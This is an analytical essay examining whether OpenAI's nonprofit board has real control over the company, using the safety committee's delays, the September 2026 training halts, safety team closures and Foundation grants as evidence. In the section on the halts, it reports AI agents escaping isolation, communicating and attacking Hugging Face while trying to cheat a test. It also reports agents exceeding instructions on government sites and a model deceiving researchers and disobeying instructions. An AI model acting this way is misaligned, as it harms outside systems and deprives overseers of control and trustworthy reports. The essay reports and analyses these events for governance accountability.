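| What management wanted | More time for tests | A general release | Not public |
| Length | About three weeks | 13 days | Not public |
| Known cost | Time against rivals | Most customers had to wait | Not public |

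Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that the nonprofit board has changed a release date. He spoke under oath about events he took part in, and his account could be checked against committee records. But OpenAI was defending itself against the accusation that it had abandoned its mission, so he had a reason to present his committee as effective.

The absence of pushback is hard to interpret. Managers may have wanted to launch but deferred to the committee's authority, which would be real control. Or they may have shared the committee's doubts and welcomed the extra time. A request for a delay implies that someone had planned an earlier date, but not that anyone felt strongly about keeping it.

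The requests suggest that directors who sit on both boards are willing, at least sometimes, to ask management to wait. If the committee decides by majority, three of its four members had to agree, including at least two of the three who now also sit on the company's board. The evidence would be stronger if both requests came after the restructuring, when those directors took on separate duties to the company, but Kolter's testimony doesn't include their dates.

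An example with invented numbers shows how much the missing details matter. Suppose a committee with real control has a 60% chance of making two such requests over the period, made up of 30% for costly delays and 30% for trivial ones. A committee with only nominal control has a 30% chance, made up of 3% for costly delays and 27% for trivial ones.

| What an outsider knows | Likelihood ratio | Belief in real control, starting from 50% |
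|---|---|---|
| Two requests, no details | 2 | 67% |
| The delays were costly | 10 | 91% |
| The delays were trivial | 1.1 | 53% |

### Whether the committee should keep its delays secret

There are good arguments for confidentiality. Employees may be more candid about a model's weaknesses if they expect their remarks to stay private. Announcing that the committee had held back a model because of its hacking ability could also show attackers what to look for, especially if the safeguards later proved weak.

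These arguments are much stronger for keeping test results secret than for keeping the number of delays secret. Kolter gave that number in open court, and it's hard to see what harm it did. The length of a delay would also usually reveal little once the model had been on sale for several months.

Secrecy also weakens the committee. If management ignored a request, employees and customers might never hear of it, so the company's reputation would suffer little. Directors who never asked for a delay would also escape criticism. The two attorneys general may know more than the public, because the leaders of both OpenAI organisations must meet their offices regularly, but those meetings are also private. Ellen Aprill, the emerita tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it's hard to know how well a company is governed when companies are "not required to make very much public".

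### Safeguards that come before the date

Counting delays can also lead outsiders to underestimate a committee that acts early. Suppose the safety committee sees a new model's first test results in March and asks for better protection against its use in cyberattacks. Management spends six weeks adding the protection, then announces a June launch and meets that date. Outsiders see no delay, but if management would otherwise have launched in early May without the protection, the committee has exercised real control by changing both the product and its timing.

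A committee probably also works better when it acts early. Before the company has promised anything to customers, a new safeguard is easier to add and management has less reason to resist it. But this makes each success weaker evidence of control, because managers might make an easy change for an adviser who had no power over them.

A passive committee could have an identical public record. Managers could arrive in March with safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group had already recommended and Altman had accepted. The committee would approve them, and the model would again launch on time in June. To tell the two committees apart, an outsider would need the launch plan from before the committee's first briefing. If the model launched with a burdensome safeguard that was missing from that plan and that management had argued against, that would be good evidence that the committee was responsible.

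Kolter's "many other times" suggest that the actual committee does not settle everything before management has a date in mind, since its questions came late enough to delay models. In asking for data, the committee acted like Aghion and Tirole's principal when she makes the effort to learn the facts before approving a project. But if it always approved the release once the data arrived, it changed the date and left the decision to management. It would have done more if the data had ever led it to demand a safeguard management had not planned.

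## The halts of September 2026: who stopped the models

OpenAI halted work twice within four days in September 2026. On Friday 25 September it paused training of its most advanced models. On Monday 28 September it confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The White House had asked for a halt with GPT-5.6 in June, but no government is known to have asked for either of the September halts, so the nonprofit board may well have caused them.

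### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They got past both barriers and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack.

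Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI patched before resuming testing on 7 July. The leaders who dealt with that outage did not realise the agents had been communicating.

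Decisions like these fall within the safety committee's remit. Not For Private Gain does not establish whether the committee heard about the earlier failures. If the warnings did not reach the leaders handling the outage, they probably did not reach a committee of part-time directors either.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that OpenAI's coming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, two days after telling the public it was still on hold, and launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

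### Two halts in four days

In early September the California attorney general's office announced an investigation of the break-in, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Later that month OpenAI published six reports of other "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models and set up a procedure for disclosing such cases.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. In one case they had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI paused training hours after the disclosure, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

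The Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1 Astra the following Monday, and OpenAI confirmed it that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) summarised the Journal's report in harsher terms, saying the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

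AP called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training, at most four weeks after the pause began. It had barred internet access during training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company also used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new training environment.

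A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available for outside testing by 17 November, when the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Even if OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 on 1 October, the newer model was available for testing within about seven weeks of that date.

### What the board is known to have done

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who acted, by public accounts | Known part of the nonprofit board or safety committee |
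|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert during testing; the test continues | On-call staff | None |
| 24 July | Review of the break-in under way | The company and outside advisers | The committee had "oversight" of the review |
| 7 to 18 August | OpenAI slows Astra and discloses a two-week training pause | Management | None |
| 28 August | Largest training run restarts | The company | None |
| 9 September | Paul Christiano joins the board and the committee | The Foundation | Gained a member |
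| 25 September | Second training pause | The company | None |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers raised concerns; the head of safety systems explained the decision | None |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that training has resumed | The company | None |

The only known account of the committee's role comes from a company spokesperson, whom Fortune (2026) quoted on 24 July as saying that OpenAI was reviewing the break-in "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Oversight could mean that the committee chose the questions and examined the evidence, or that it received a briefing. The spokesperson was describing the review and did not credit the committee with stopping anything.

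OpenAI wrote at length about its response in two August posts but mentioned neither the nonprofit board nor the committee. It said that in future, when monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Part-time directors could not do that job, so their control over training would have to come from setting the rules for a halt or deciding when work may start again.

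AP's reports on the two September halts do not mention the board either. This is only modest evidence that the board was passive, because the committee keeps its work confidential. But OpenAI had reason to credit its directors if it could, as Altman and Taylor did in May 2025.

### Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September, 16 days before the second training pause and about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for a second director outside the company's board. Not For Private Gain had complained that, ten months after the restructuring, OpenAI still had not named one. *OpenAI Report Card* says the timing looked like a public relations move during an uproar over safety.

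Christiano's own explanation was that the danger had become urgent. He argued that AI might be able to do AI research by itself within several months, though it might take several years. Each generation of AI could then help build a better one. He thought six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made in nearly a decade.

He was also concerned that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had shown this was "not just a theoretical possibility".

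He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it did what the situation required, and he listed slowing development among the things a company can do on its own. He also wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify.

OpenAI had already paused training once before he joined, so the pause two weeks after his arrival was not necessarily his doing. He also seems to have agreed with management about the danger. He wrote that the board and the company's leaders were taking it seriously, and he expressed sympathy with a recent post on the subject by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. His arrival may have strengthened the case for caution inside the company, but there is no sign that he had to overcome anyone's resistance.

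Even if OpenAI chose him partly for its image, his reputation for work on AI safety gave the committee some leverage. If he disagreed with management, he could resign and explain why, which would embarrass the company.

### Six possible causes

Several pressures pushed OpenAI toward a halt in September, so the halt alone doesn't show what caused it. But its details should differ depending on the cause.

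| Possible cause | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The board's pressure | A request from the committee before the decision, and managers who wanted to continue | No such request is public |
| Researchers' objections | Poor test results for the model in question, while other models go ahead | Both happened |
| Management's own judgement | Earlier halts and public calls for caution | Both happened |
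| Legal exposure | Halts soon after damaging disclosures, and caution about every launch | Training stopped within hours of a disclosure, but OpenAI launched three models that month |
| The coming share sale | Visible caution at little cost to revenue | Existing products stayed on sale, but OpenAI gave up a planned launch |
| The White House meeting | An announcement just before the meeting, and a quick return to normal | The announcement came a day before, but training stayed paused for weeks |

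The researchers' objections best explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in particular. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only a week earlier, so a general fear of new releases would not explain the decision. AP reported that OpenAI acted on concerns its researchers had raised, and Jain explained the decision in terms of this model's behaviour. But the researchers had no authority to cancel a launch, so someone senior must have accepted their view.

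Altman had good reason to accept it, since he had been calling for a slowdown. In August he wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, a forum comment on his announcement, quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted shared standards across the field but "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Pachocki and Greg Brockman also announced the August pause, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so three of the company's most senior people had publicly defended stopping before September.

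Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, made a similar decision, pausing some of its training for several weeks after two incidents involving its own models, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic has no nonprofit parent like the Foundation, though a trust helps choose its directors. Its pause shows that managers at a leading AI company might stop training after such incidents without an instruction from a board like OpenAI's.

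Legal exposure probably made the decision easier. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office had already raised "potential negligence" at OpenAI and called for a full congressional investigation. Another break-in after so many warnings would have looked much worse in court. In November, California sued over the first break-in, and that case may produce internal records. But if lawyers had controlled the company's decisions, they would presumably also have worried about the three models it launched in September.

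The share sale is a less useful explanation because it could account for almost any decision. A company preparing to sell shares wants to avoid a scandal but also wants a new model to show investors.

Brockman was expected at the White House meeting on Tuesday, which may explain why OpenAI wanted to look careful that Monday. However, the Journal published first, so its reporters may have determined the date. President Trump had also just told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to think a halt would please him.

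The board could still have contributed. Its members might have supported the researchers privately, or told Altman that they would back him if investors complained. The available evidence is consistent with this, but equally consistent with the directors learning of both decisions afterwards.

### Why the cost is not enough

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the August pause. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing needed to investigate the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay probably did more harm, although Anthropic also paused, which limited how far OpenAI could fall behind its closest rival.

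The cost of the halts makes it unlikely that managers were just humouring the board, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the directors had kept quiet.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that managers would halt on their own after 70% of such incidents, and that a board with real control would force a halt in half of the remaining cases. The probability of a halt is then 85% if the board's control is real and 70% if it is nominal, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A reader who thought real control was 50% likely before the halt should now consider it about 55% likely.

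If managers had been determined to continue and would have halted on their own only 10% of the time, the two probabilities would be 55% and 10%, a ratio of 5.5. The same reader should then move to 85%, even though the halt could cost exactly as much in both cases.

Evidence of a real dispute would have to show that managers still wanted to launch once they knew how the model behaved. OpenAI's plan for an October launch does not show this, because managers can change their minds when they see poor results.

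When OpenAI halted its models in September, it gave up weeks of training and a planned launch because of how they behaved. That should count in its favour when judging how carefully it works. But managers can abandon a safety policy. They might change their minds if a rival pulled ahead, money ran short or a new chief executive took over, and only a board with real control could then keep the models stopped.

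The decisions to restart are therefore a better test of the board's influence than the halts. Everyone may agree to stop on the day of an embarrassing disclosure, but each further week of waiting costs the company more and gives management a stronger reason to resume. A committee that won two more weeks of testing against management's wishes would have shown real control, even if it had no part in the original halt.

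The restart of OpenAI's largest training run on 28 August gave the committee an occasion to insist that the company update its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level. On 18 August, by which time it was treating Astra as having reached that level, OpenAI promised a revision. Not For Private Gain's September review found that OpenAI still had not updated the framework to set out safeguards for such models, and criticised the company for improvising them.

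The committee might reasonably have thought the new safeguards mattered more than the document describing them. If it wanted the framework revised first, it did not get that revision.

### Whether anyone answered for the break-in

A board can show control after a failure by holding someone accountable. OpenAI admitted that the break-in "should never have occurred" and that its staff had responded poorly to early warnings. In its August account, it announced new rules for raising concerns and for stopping or restarting a run, but no dismissal or other penalty. Its previous head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack did not cause it.

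There is a reasonable argument against punishing anyone, because employees who fear for their jobs report fewer mistakes, and the on-call staff in June did not know what the agents would do in July. The argument is stronger for junior staff than for the executives responsible for how warnings travelled through the company. The nonprofit board could have asked those executives to explain themselves without firing anybody, and published its conclusions.

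The committee could also have commissioned its own inquiry. Instead, the company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates cover the attack on Hugging Face but leave out the signs in May, the alert on 27 June and the handling of the outage on 4 July. OpenAI did not hide these episodes, which it described in its own report with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. But a committee trying to find out who had missed the warnings would have wanted the independent investigators to start in May.

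The neglected charity-care reports in the St. David's case raised similar doubts about control. The comparison is imperfect because the board may have reprimanded someone at OpenAI privately, and new safeguards may have been more useful than a reprimand.

Three safety researchers are the only people known to have lost their jobs. OpenAI dismissed them for a "breach of trust", and they accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They had helped investigate the break-in, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

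OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, and the involvement of the dismissed people in the investigation does not prove that they were dismissed because of it. But OpenAI had said that the safety committee was overseeing that investigation, so the committee had an obvious interest in why they were dismissed. If the committee examined the dismissals independently, its findings would show more about who controls the company than either September halt, because management had already taken a position on them.

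## Moving money, staff and computing power to safety

A board can also control safety through the budget. The nonprofit board shows this control when it makes the company use money, staff time or computing power for safety that management would have used for something else. A rise in safety spending alone doesn't show that the board is in control, because management may have wanted it too.

Arguments about OpenAI's spending often mix up the company's own safety budget, which pays for researchers, chips and tests; the Foundation's grants to outside organisations; and OpenAI's promises about future spending. Only a change in the company's own budget would meet the test directly, because grants go elsewhere and promises don't change the budget until the company keeps them.

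### The promise of 20% of computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike, the head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, then both chief scientist and a director of the nonprofit. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had already secured on the problem, spread over four years. Computing power here means mostly time on specialised chips.

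The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it did not grow as the company added more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and spread the promised 20 evenly over four years, at 5 a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the promise would take up 5% of its computing power in the first year and 0.6% in the fourth.

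The team did not know how to count the 20% either. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team's work said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% at first with most of the total in the fourth year. All six of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount.

OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's actual share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

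OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but the wording of the promise gives it a partial defence. It had written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so computing power for other teams' alignment research might count. The four years also run until July 2027. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview recorded that summer, Leike gave mid-2027 as the target for solving the problem. OpenAI could therefore say it had not yet missed a deadline. That defence would be stronger if OpenAI had not closed the team after ten months, or if it had published a running total.

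### Whether the board tried to enforce it

Keeping the promise would have been weak evidence of board control, because a company can keep its word without a board forcing it to. The shortfall is a more useful test because it gave the directors a clear occasion to act. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit could in principle make any decision about the business, including how to divide its chips.

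Sutskever's position makes the case more awkward for the board. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage went back to the team's beginning, when Sutskever led it and sat on the nonprofit board. Five others said it got worse after the board tried and failed to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever never came back to work after that, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. If the first account is right, even a director of the nonprofit could not get the promised chips for his own team. If the shortage mostly began after November, Sutskever's personal influence had been protecting the team, rather than the board's control of the company.

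The other directors may have known about the problem. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an anonymous summary of The New Yorker's reporting, Leike complained to the directors in writing that OpenAI put "the product and revenue above all else". The summary is a weak source for such an important letter, but if the quotation is accurate, the person running the team had warned the directors. The date of the letter would also matter, because the settlement that restored Altman replaced most of the board.

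Nobody has shown that the directors ever demanded the computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a shortfall would last ten months 80% of the time under a board with nominal control, and 30% of the time under a board with real control that wanted the promise kept. A reader who began at 50% would then lower the probability of real control to 27%. But a board with real control might not have cared about the promise, and the chance of the shortfall would then also be 80%. If such a board was equally likely to care or not, the reader would lower the probability only to 41%.

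This evidence also mostly concerns earlier directors. Only two current directors, Altman and Adam D'Angelo, were on the board when OpenAI made the promise.

### Four safety teams closed in about two years

OpenAI has since closed three more teams that worked on safety or on the company's mission. The evidence is much better for the two closures in 2024 than for the two in 2026.

| Team | Its work | Closed | Evidence for the closure |
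|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | May 2024 | Kahn's report at the time |
| AGI Readiness | The risks of AGI and how to reduce them | Late 2024 | A former member's testimony |
| Mission Alignment | Turning safety principles into daily practice | February 2026 | A small website |
| Preparedness | Not described in the scorecard that reported the closure | Shortly before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | A critical campaign's scorecard |

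OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team would become part of broader research efforts. The Mendocino Voice dated the closure to the end of 2024 in its report on Rosie Campbell's testimony in the Musk trial, but Kahn had already described it in May 2024.

Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which was particularly worried that a few companies would control most of the world's AI capability. She learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was closing the team. Members could look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did that work.

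Mission Alignment had six members and lasted 16 months, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*. It would therefore have started around October 2024, shortly before AGI Readiness closed. *OpenAI Report Card* says that Preparedness ended. At one point it implies that OpenAI closed all four teams after the October 2025 restructuring, although two had closed in 2024.

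OpenAI said that Superalignment's staff and work moved to other teams, which is a reasonable but incomplete explanation. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may influence the model more than a separate group writing papers would. When Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and they put more weight on models under development than on theories about future ones. Total safety spending can rise while the number of safety teams falls. OpenAI still had a head of safety systems in September 2026.

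Moving people to other teams preserves their work only if they stay and keep doing it. By August 2024, John Schulman, a co-founder, and at least seven other safety researchers had followed Sutskever and Leike out of the company, according to Fortune (2024). Separate teams also have leaders who notice when their budget shrinks and can complain, as Leike did. Once the work is spread across the company, part-time directors will find it harder to see how much is being done.

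The closures are weak evidence about who controls OpenAI. Neither Kahn's report nor the coverage of Campbell's testimony describes the nonprofit board asking for a closure or trying to prevent one. The directors may have agreed with management that the teams were in the wrong place, or regarded staffing as management's business. If the board had wanted to keep a team and been overruled, that would be evidence that its control is nominal, but no such dispute is public.

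OpenAI shifted computing power to safety more recently, when it added monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face. The monitoring used an estimated 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, so the match with the 2023 figure of 20% is a coincidence. Unlike the 2023 figure, this one refers to computing power already in use. But OpenAI did not credit the nonprofit board with the change, so it does not meet the test either.

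### The word "safely"

Critics often mention the closures together with a change in OpenAI's mission statement. *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI "quietly" took safety out of the wording during the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation now states its mission on its website as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely".

The removal of "safely" from the mission statement is relevant, but it proves little. The new wording closely matches the charitable purpose that Not For Private Gain quotes from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation. The old wording did not visibly help Superalignment, because executives were refusing the team's requests for chips while "safely" was still in the statement. The restructuring that removed the word also produced the memorandum, which lets the safety committee halt a release.

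The wording could still matter in a lawsuit. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, so lawyers might argue about what the mission includes. Without the word, a company that wanted to release a risky model would find it slightly easier to defend the decision. It would still be hard, because a model that caused a catastrophe would hardly benefit all of humanity. Knowing who proposed the deletion and whether any director opposed it would be more useful as evidence of control.

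### What the Foundation owns and gives away

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion in assets, according to the tax filing obtained by The New York Times, whose report appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost none of that was cash. About $140.2 billion was equity in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares.

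OpenAI has pledged $25 billion of the Foundation's money to two areas, curing diseases and "AI resilience", which means helping society cope with the risks of AI. In January 2026 it declined to give a timetable, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). That March, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly toward the pledge.

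The Foundation seems to be ahead of that schedule, at least in commitments. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The nonprofit gave away only $7.5 million in 2024.

The community grants come from two rounds of the People-First AI Fund, which the OpenAI Foundation describes in *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026). *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced the money for scientific data. The grants for AI resilience and the first grants for life sciences appear in *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the Foundation's resilience programme.

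| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| First community fund, from December 2025 | $50 million | 208 local organisations, then a smaller second group |
| Life sciences, April 2026 | $100 million | Research on diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| AI resilience, mid-2026 | More than $130 million, not yet final when announced | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people |
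| Public data for health, September 2026 | More than $125 million | Scientific datasets open to researchers |
| Second community fund, October 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits |

These programmes total about $455 million. The resilience grants make up less than a third of that, and making AI models themselves safer is one of their four purposes. So even if grants count as safety spending, only part of the total does.

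The $1 billion of commitments is about 0.6% of the Foundation's reported assets. Most large American foundations must pay out 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is legally a public charity, so the rule does not apply. It also can't spend shares like cash. Don Howard, the head of the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money", though that was before most of the 2026 programmes.

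### Why generous grants can coexist with no control

Under OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company but kept valuable shares and a charitable staff. It could therefore have made much the same grants without control as the Foundation makes now. Since the grants are about as likely whether control is real or nominal, they are little evidence either way.

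California has older examples of foundations that could give away a great deal of money without running the companies that generated it. In the 1990s, nonprofit health insurers there became for-profit companies, and the state required them to preserve their charitable assets for the public. The new foundations, including the California Endowment, had boards separate from those companies, so their grants were not evidence that they ran an insurer.

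Management also has little reason to object to the grants, which go to outside organisations, improve OpenAI's reputation and, in several cases, pay scientists to use AI. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program, whether they're spending $50 million or $50 billion". She is right that the size of the programme doesn't show who controls the company, though her description is harsh on the people doing the work, and the research may prove very valuable.

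Grants could even make the board less willing to oppose management. Taylor has written that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth, and the more the nonprofit can give away. A director who believes this may think that delaying a model takes money away from Alzheimer's research. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the Foundation to spread its wealth across other assets. Selling some ordinary shares would reduce this conflict, and the Foundation would keep its power to appoint the company's directors because that power comes from a separate class of stock.

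Some grants might still change what OpenAI does. Zaremba argues that AI companies' own safety spending is not enough and that independent institutions are needed to evaluate models. An evaluator funded by the Foundation could find a serious flaw in an OpenAI model and embarrass the company into fixing it. That would only show influence, because management could refuse. It would be evidence of control if the board made the company give the evaluator access to an unreleased model after management had refused.

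### The claim on the company's own staff and research

The Foundation could move resources more directly by using its contractual right to the company's employees, models and research. The memorandum also requires the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, and Not For Private Gain questioned in November 2025 whether the Foundation had done so, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The Foundation could use the contract to meet that duty, for example by asking for 30 of the company's engineers to run the committee's own tests on each new model.

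The nonprofit is not publicly known to have made such a demand. Taylor's update names several people who moved from the company to the Foundation. They include Zaremba and Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, who was to lead the Foundation's work with civil society. Taylor presents them as new hires and does not suggest that management wanted to keep them. Their experience may help the Foundation understand the company, but their job is to run grant programmes, not to check OpenAI's models.

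Neither Taylor nor Zaremba mentions using the contract, but this is only weak evidence that the nonprofit hasn't used it, because both were writing about grants and the safety committee keeps its work confidential. If the committee obtained those 30 engineers while management wanted them for the next model, and kept them as long as it needed them, the board would have passed the test without spending any of its $167 billion.

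## What the absence of visible conflict shows

Outsiders have not seen the nonprofit board impose a major decision on unwilling managers since November 2023. In an October 2025 statement, *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen concluded that the company runs the nonprofit, not the other way round. Five months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had told California's attorney general that the nonprofit oversees and controls it. The lack of visible conflict is compatible with both positions. The more often outsiders would notice a board with real control restraining its managers, the more this lack of conflict favours Public Citizen's position.

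### Public Citizen's argument

Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, gave the argument in a sentence on the day the restructuring closed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, he said that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values" on the for-profit. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

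1. If the nonprofit board controlled the company, outsiders would sometimes see it restrain the company.
2. Since November 2023, outsiders have not seen it do so.
3. The board's control is therefore illusory.

Weissman chose that starting date because he thinks the lack of visible conflict since then followed a defeat for the board. In Marketplace's *With OpenAI seeking profits, activist seeks payback to the public* (2025), he described the dismissal of Sam Altman as the board "trying to exercise control over the for-profit affiliate and losing". His argument therefore rests on what he sees as a defeat as well as the quiet after it, since a board that has just lost a fight has good reason to avoid another.

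The second premise was close to true in October 2025, but Public Citizen's phrase "no evidence whatsoever" is now too strong. Zico Kolter has since testified that the safety committee formally requested a delay twice. Nobody has publicly identified a decision that the board imposed over management's opposition, so a weaker version of the premise still holds.

The same statement says there is "only evidence of the reverse", and Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* (September 2025) gives examples. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that regulating AI was essential, but by early 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws. In January 2025 the board appointed Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior managing director at the investment firm BlackRock, and its chair praised his skill in "complex and dynamic commercial landscapes". Altman reportedly planned to co-found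 Merge Labs, a company that would connect brains to computers, with money from OpenAI's venture arm. The letter also accuses OpenAI of leading the industry in releasing risky products, such as chatbots that seem human.

These examples are consistent with a company that puts profit first. They are evidence that the board lacks control only if the directors wanted something else, and none of them shows what the directors wanted. If the board approved of the lobbying, the company did what its board wanted, and the right criticism is that the directors neglected the mission.

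Public Citizen comes close to this view when it predicts that the Foundation will leave its power "dormant", since different directors could still use a dormant power. The group's proposed remedy also assumes that the power is real. Public Citizen wants the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to independent charities, and in its letter it calls the controlling interest the most significant of those assets.

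The first premise is harder to test because it combines two claims: that a controlling board would sometimes restrain the company, and that outsiders would find out when it did.

### Why outsiders might see nothing

At least six different situations inside OpenAI would look equally quiet from outside, and more than one could hold at once on different subjects.

| Explanation for the silence | What would be happening | Does the board have real control? |
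|---|---|---|
| Anticipated reactions | Managers drop plans they expect the board to refuse | Yes |
| Confidentiality | The board overrules managers in private | Yes |
| Shared aims | Both sides independently want the same things | Only if the board could still win a disagreement |
| No serious disagreement | Nothing important has divided them yet | Untested |
| A board that is not told | Managers act before the directors hear of the plan | Not on those matters |
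| A captured board | Directors adopt management's view or are unwilling to oppose it | No |

Directors can't object to a plan they don't know about, so there may be no visible conflict even over a plan that would have made them furious. OpenAI's directors have been left uninformed before, when they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

Shared aims and capture are the hardest explanations to tell apart. OpenAI says that the Foundation and the company "have the same mission", which would explain why they seldom quarrel. But directors who had uncritically adopted management's idea of the mission would seldom quarrel with management either.

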